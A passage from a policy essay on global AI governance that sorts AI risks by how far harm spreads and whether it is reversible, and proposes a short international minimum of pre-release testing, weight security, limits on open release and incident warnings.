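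Governments may not agree on a minimum until something goes badly wrong. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) examines how a crisis could lead to global coordination and recommends preparing for one. Rules drafted and contacts agreed in advance would help governments act within days. If the crisis is an engineered pandemic, though, this preparation would be a poor substitute for prevention.

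### Which risks need a common minimum

Whether a risk needs a common minimum depends on how far the harm spreads and whether anyone can reverse it. Harm counts as spreading here if it reaches people whose government cannot keep it out. A biased loan-scoring program sold in 20 countries does not count, because each government can ban it.

Severity ratings do not show whether a harm would cross borders. The top level of the scale used by Saeri and colleagues includes a power failure across several countries, but also more than a million deaths, which could all happen in one large country.

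| Risk | How far the harm spreads | Whether it is reversible | Best approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair hiring or marking of school essays | Mostly within the country using the tool | Often, through a new decision or compensation | National choice |
| Faulty medical AI | Patients in countries that allow it | Not for patients who die | National choice, with shared incident reports |
| Job losses | Mostly national, though foreign competitors can cause them | Slowly and at a high cost | National choice |
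| Scams and sexual deepfakes | Across borders | Sometimes for money, rarely for images | National laws, with police cooperation |
| Cyberattacks using frontier models | Across borders, sometimes within hours | Victims can restore many systems, but nobody can recall an open model | Common minimum |
| Help with biological weapons | Potentially worldwide | No | Common minimum |
| Loss of human control over AI | Potentially worldwide | Possibly not | Common minimum |

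Irreversible harm is not enough by itself to justify an international minimum. Faulty medical AI can cause deaths, but the government that approved the product answers to the patients and can withdraw it. Scams cause harm across borders, but they don't justify a minimum for frontier models because criminals can run most scams with much weaker ones. Victims would benefit more if police shared evidence and froze stolen money quickly.

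For the last three risks, the minimum could be short. Developers would test their most capable models for these dangers before release and protect the weights from theft. They would not openly release a model above an agreed level of danger. Governments would promptly warn each other about serious incidents. Any country could set stricter requirements, and none would have to change its rules on hiring, copyright or chatbots.

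The limit on open release should differ for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Software companies can fix the flaws that a model finds, so delaying its release by several months might remove much of the danger, provided that hospitals and other users install the fixes. A pandemic virus has no equivalent fix. Vaccines take time to develop and distribute, and some people would die in the meantime. A model that gives an amateur substantial help in making such a virus should therefore not be released openly until there is good evidence that the danger has passed, even if its home government considers the risk acceptable.
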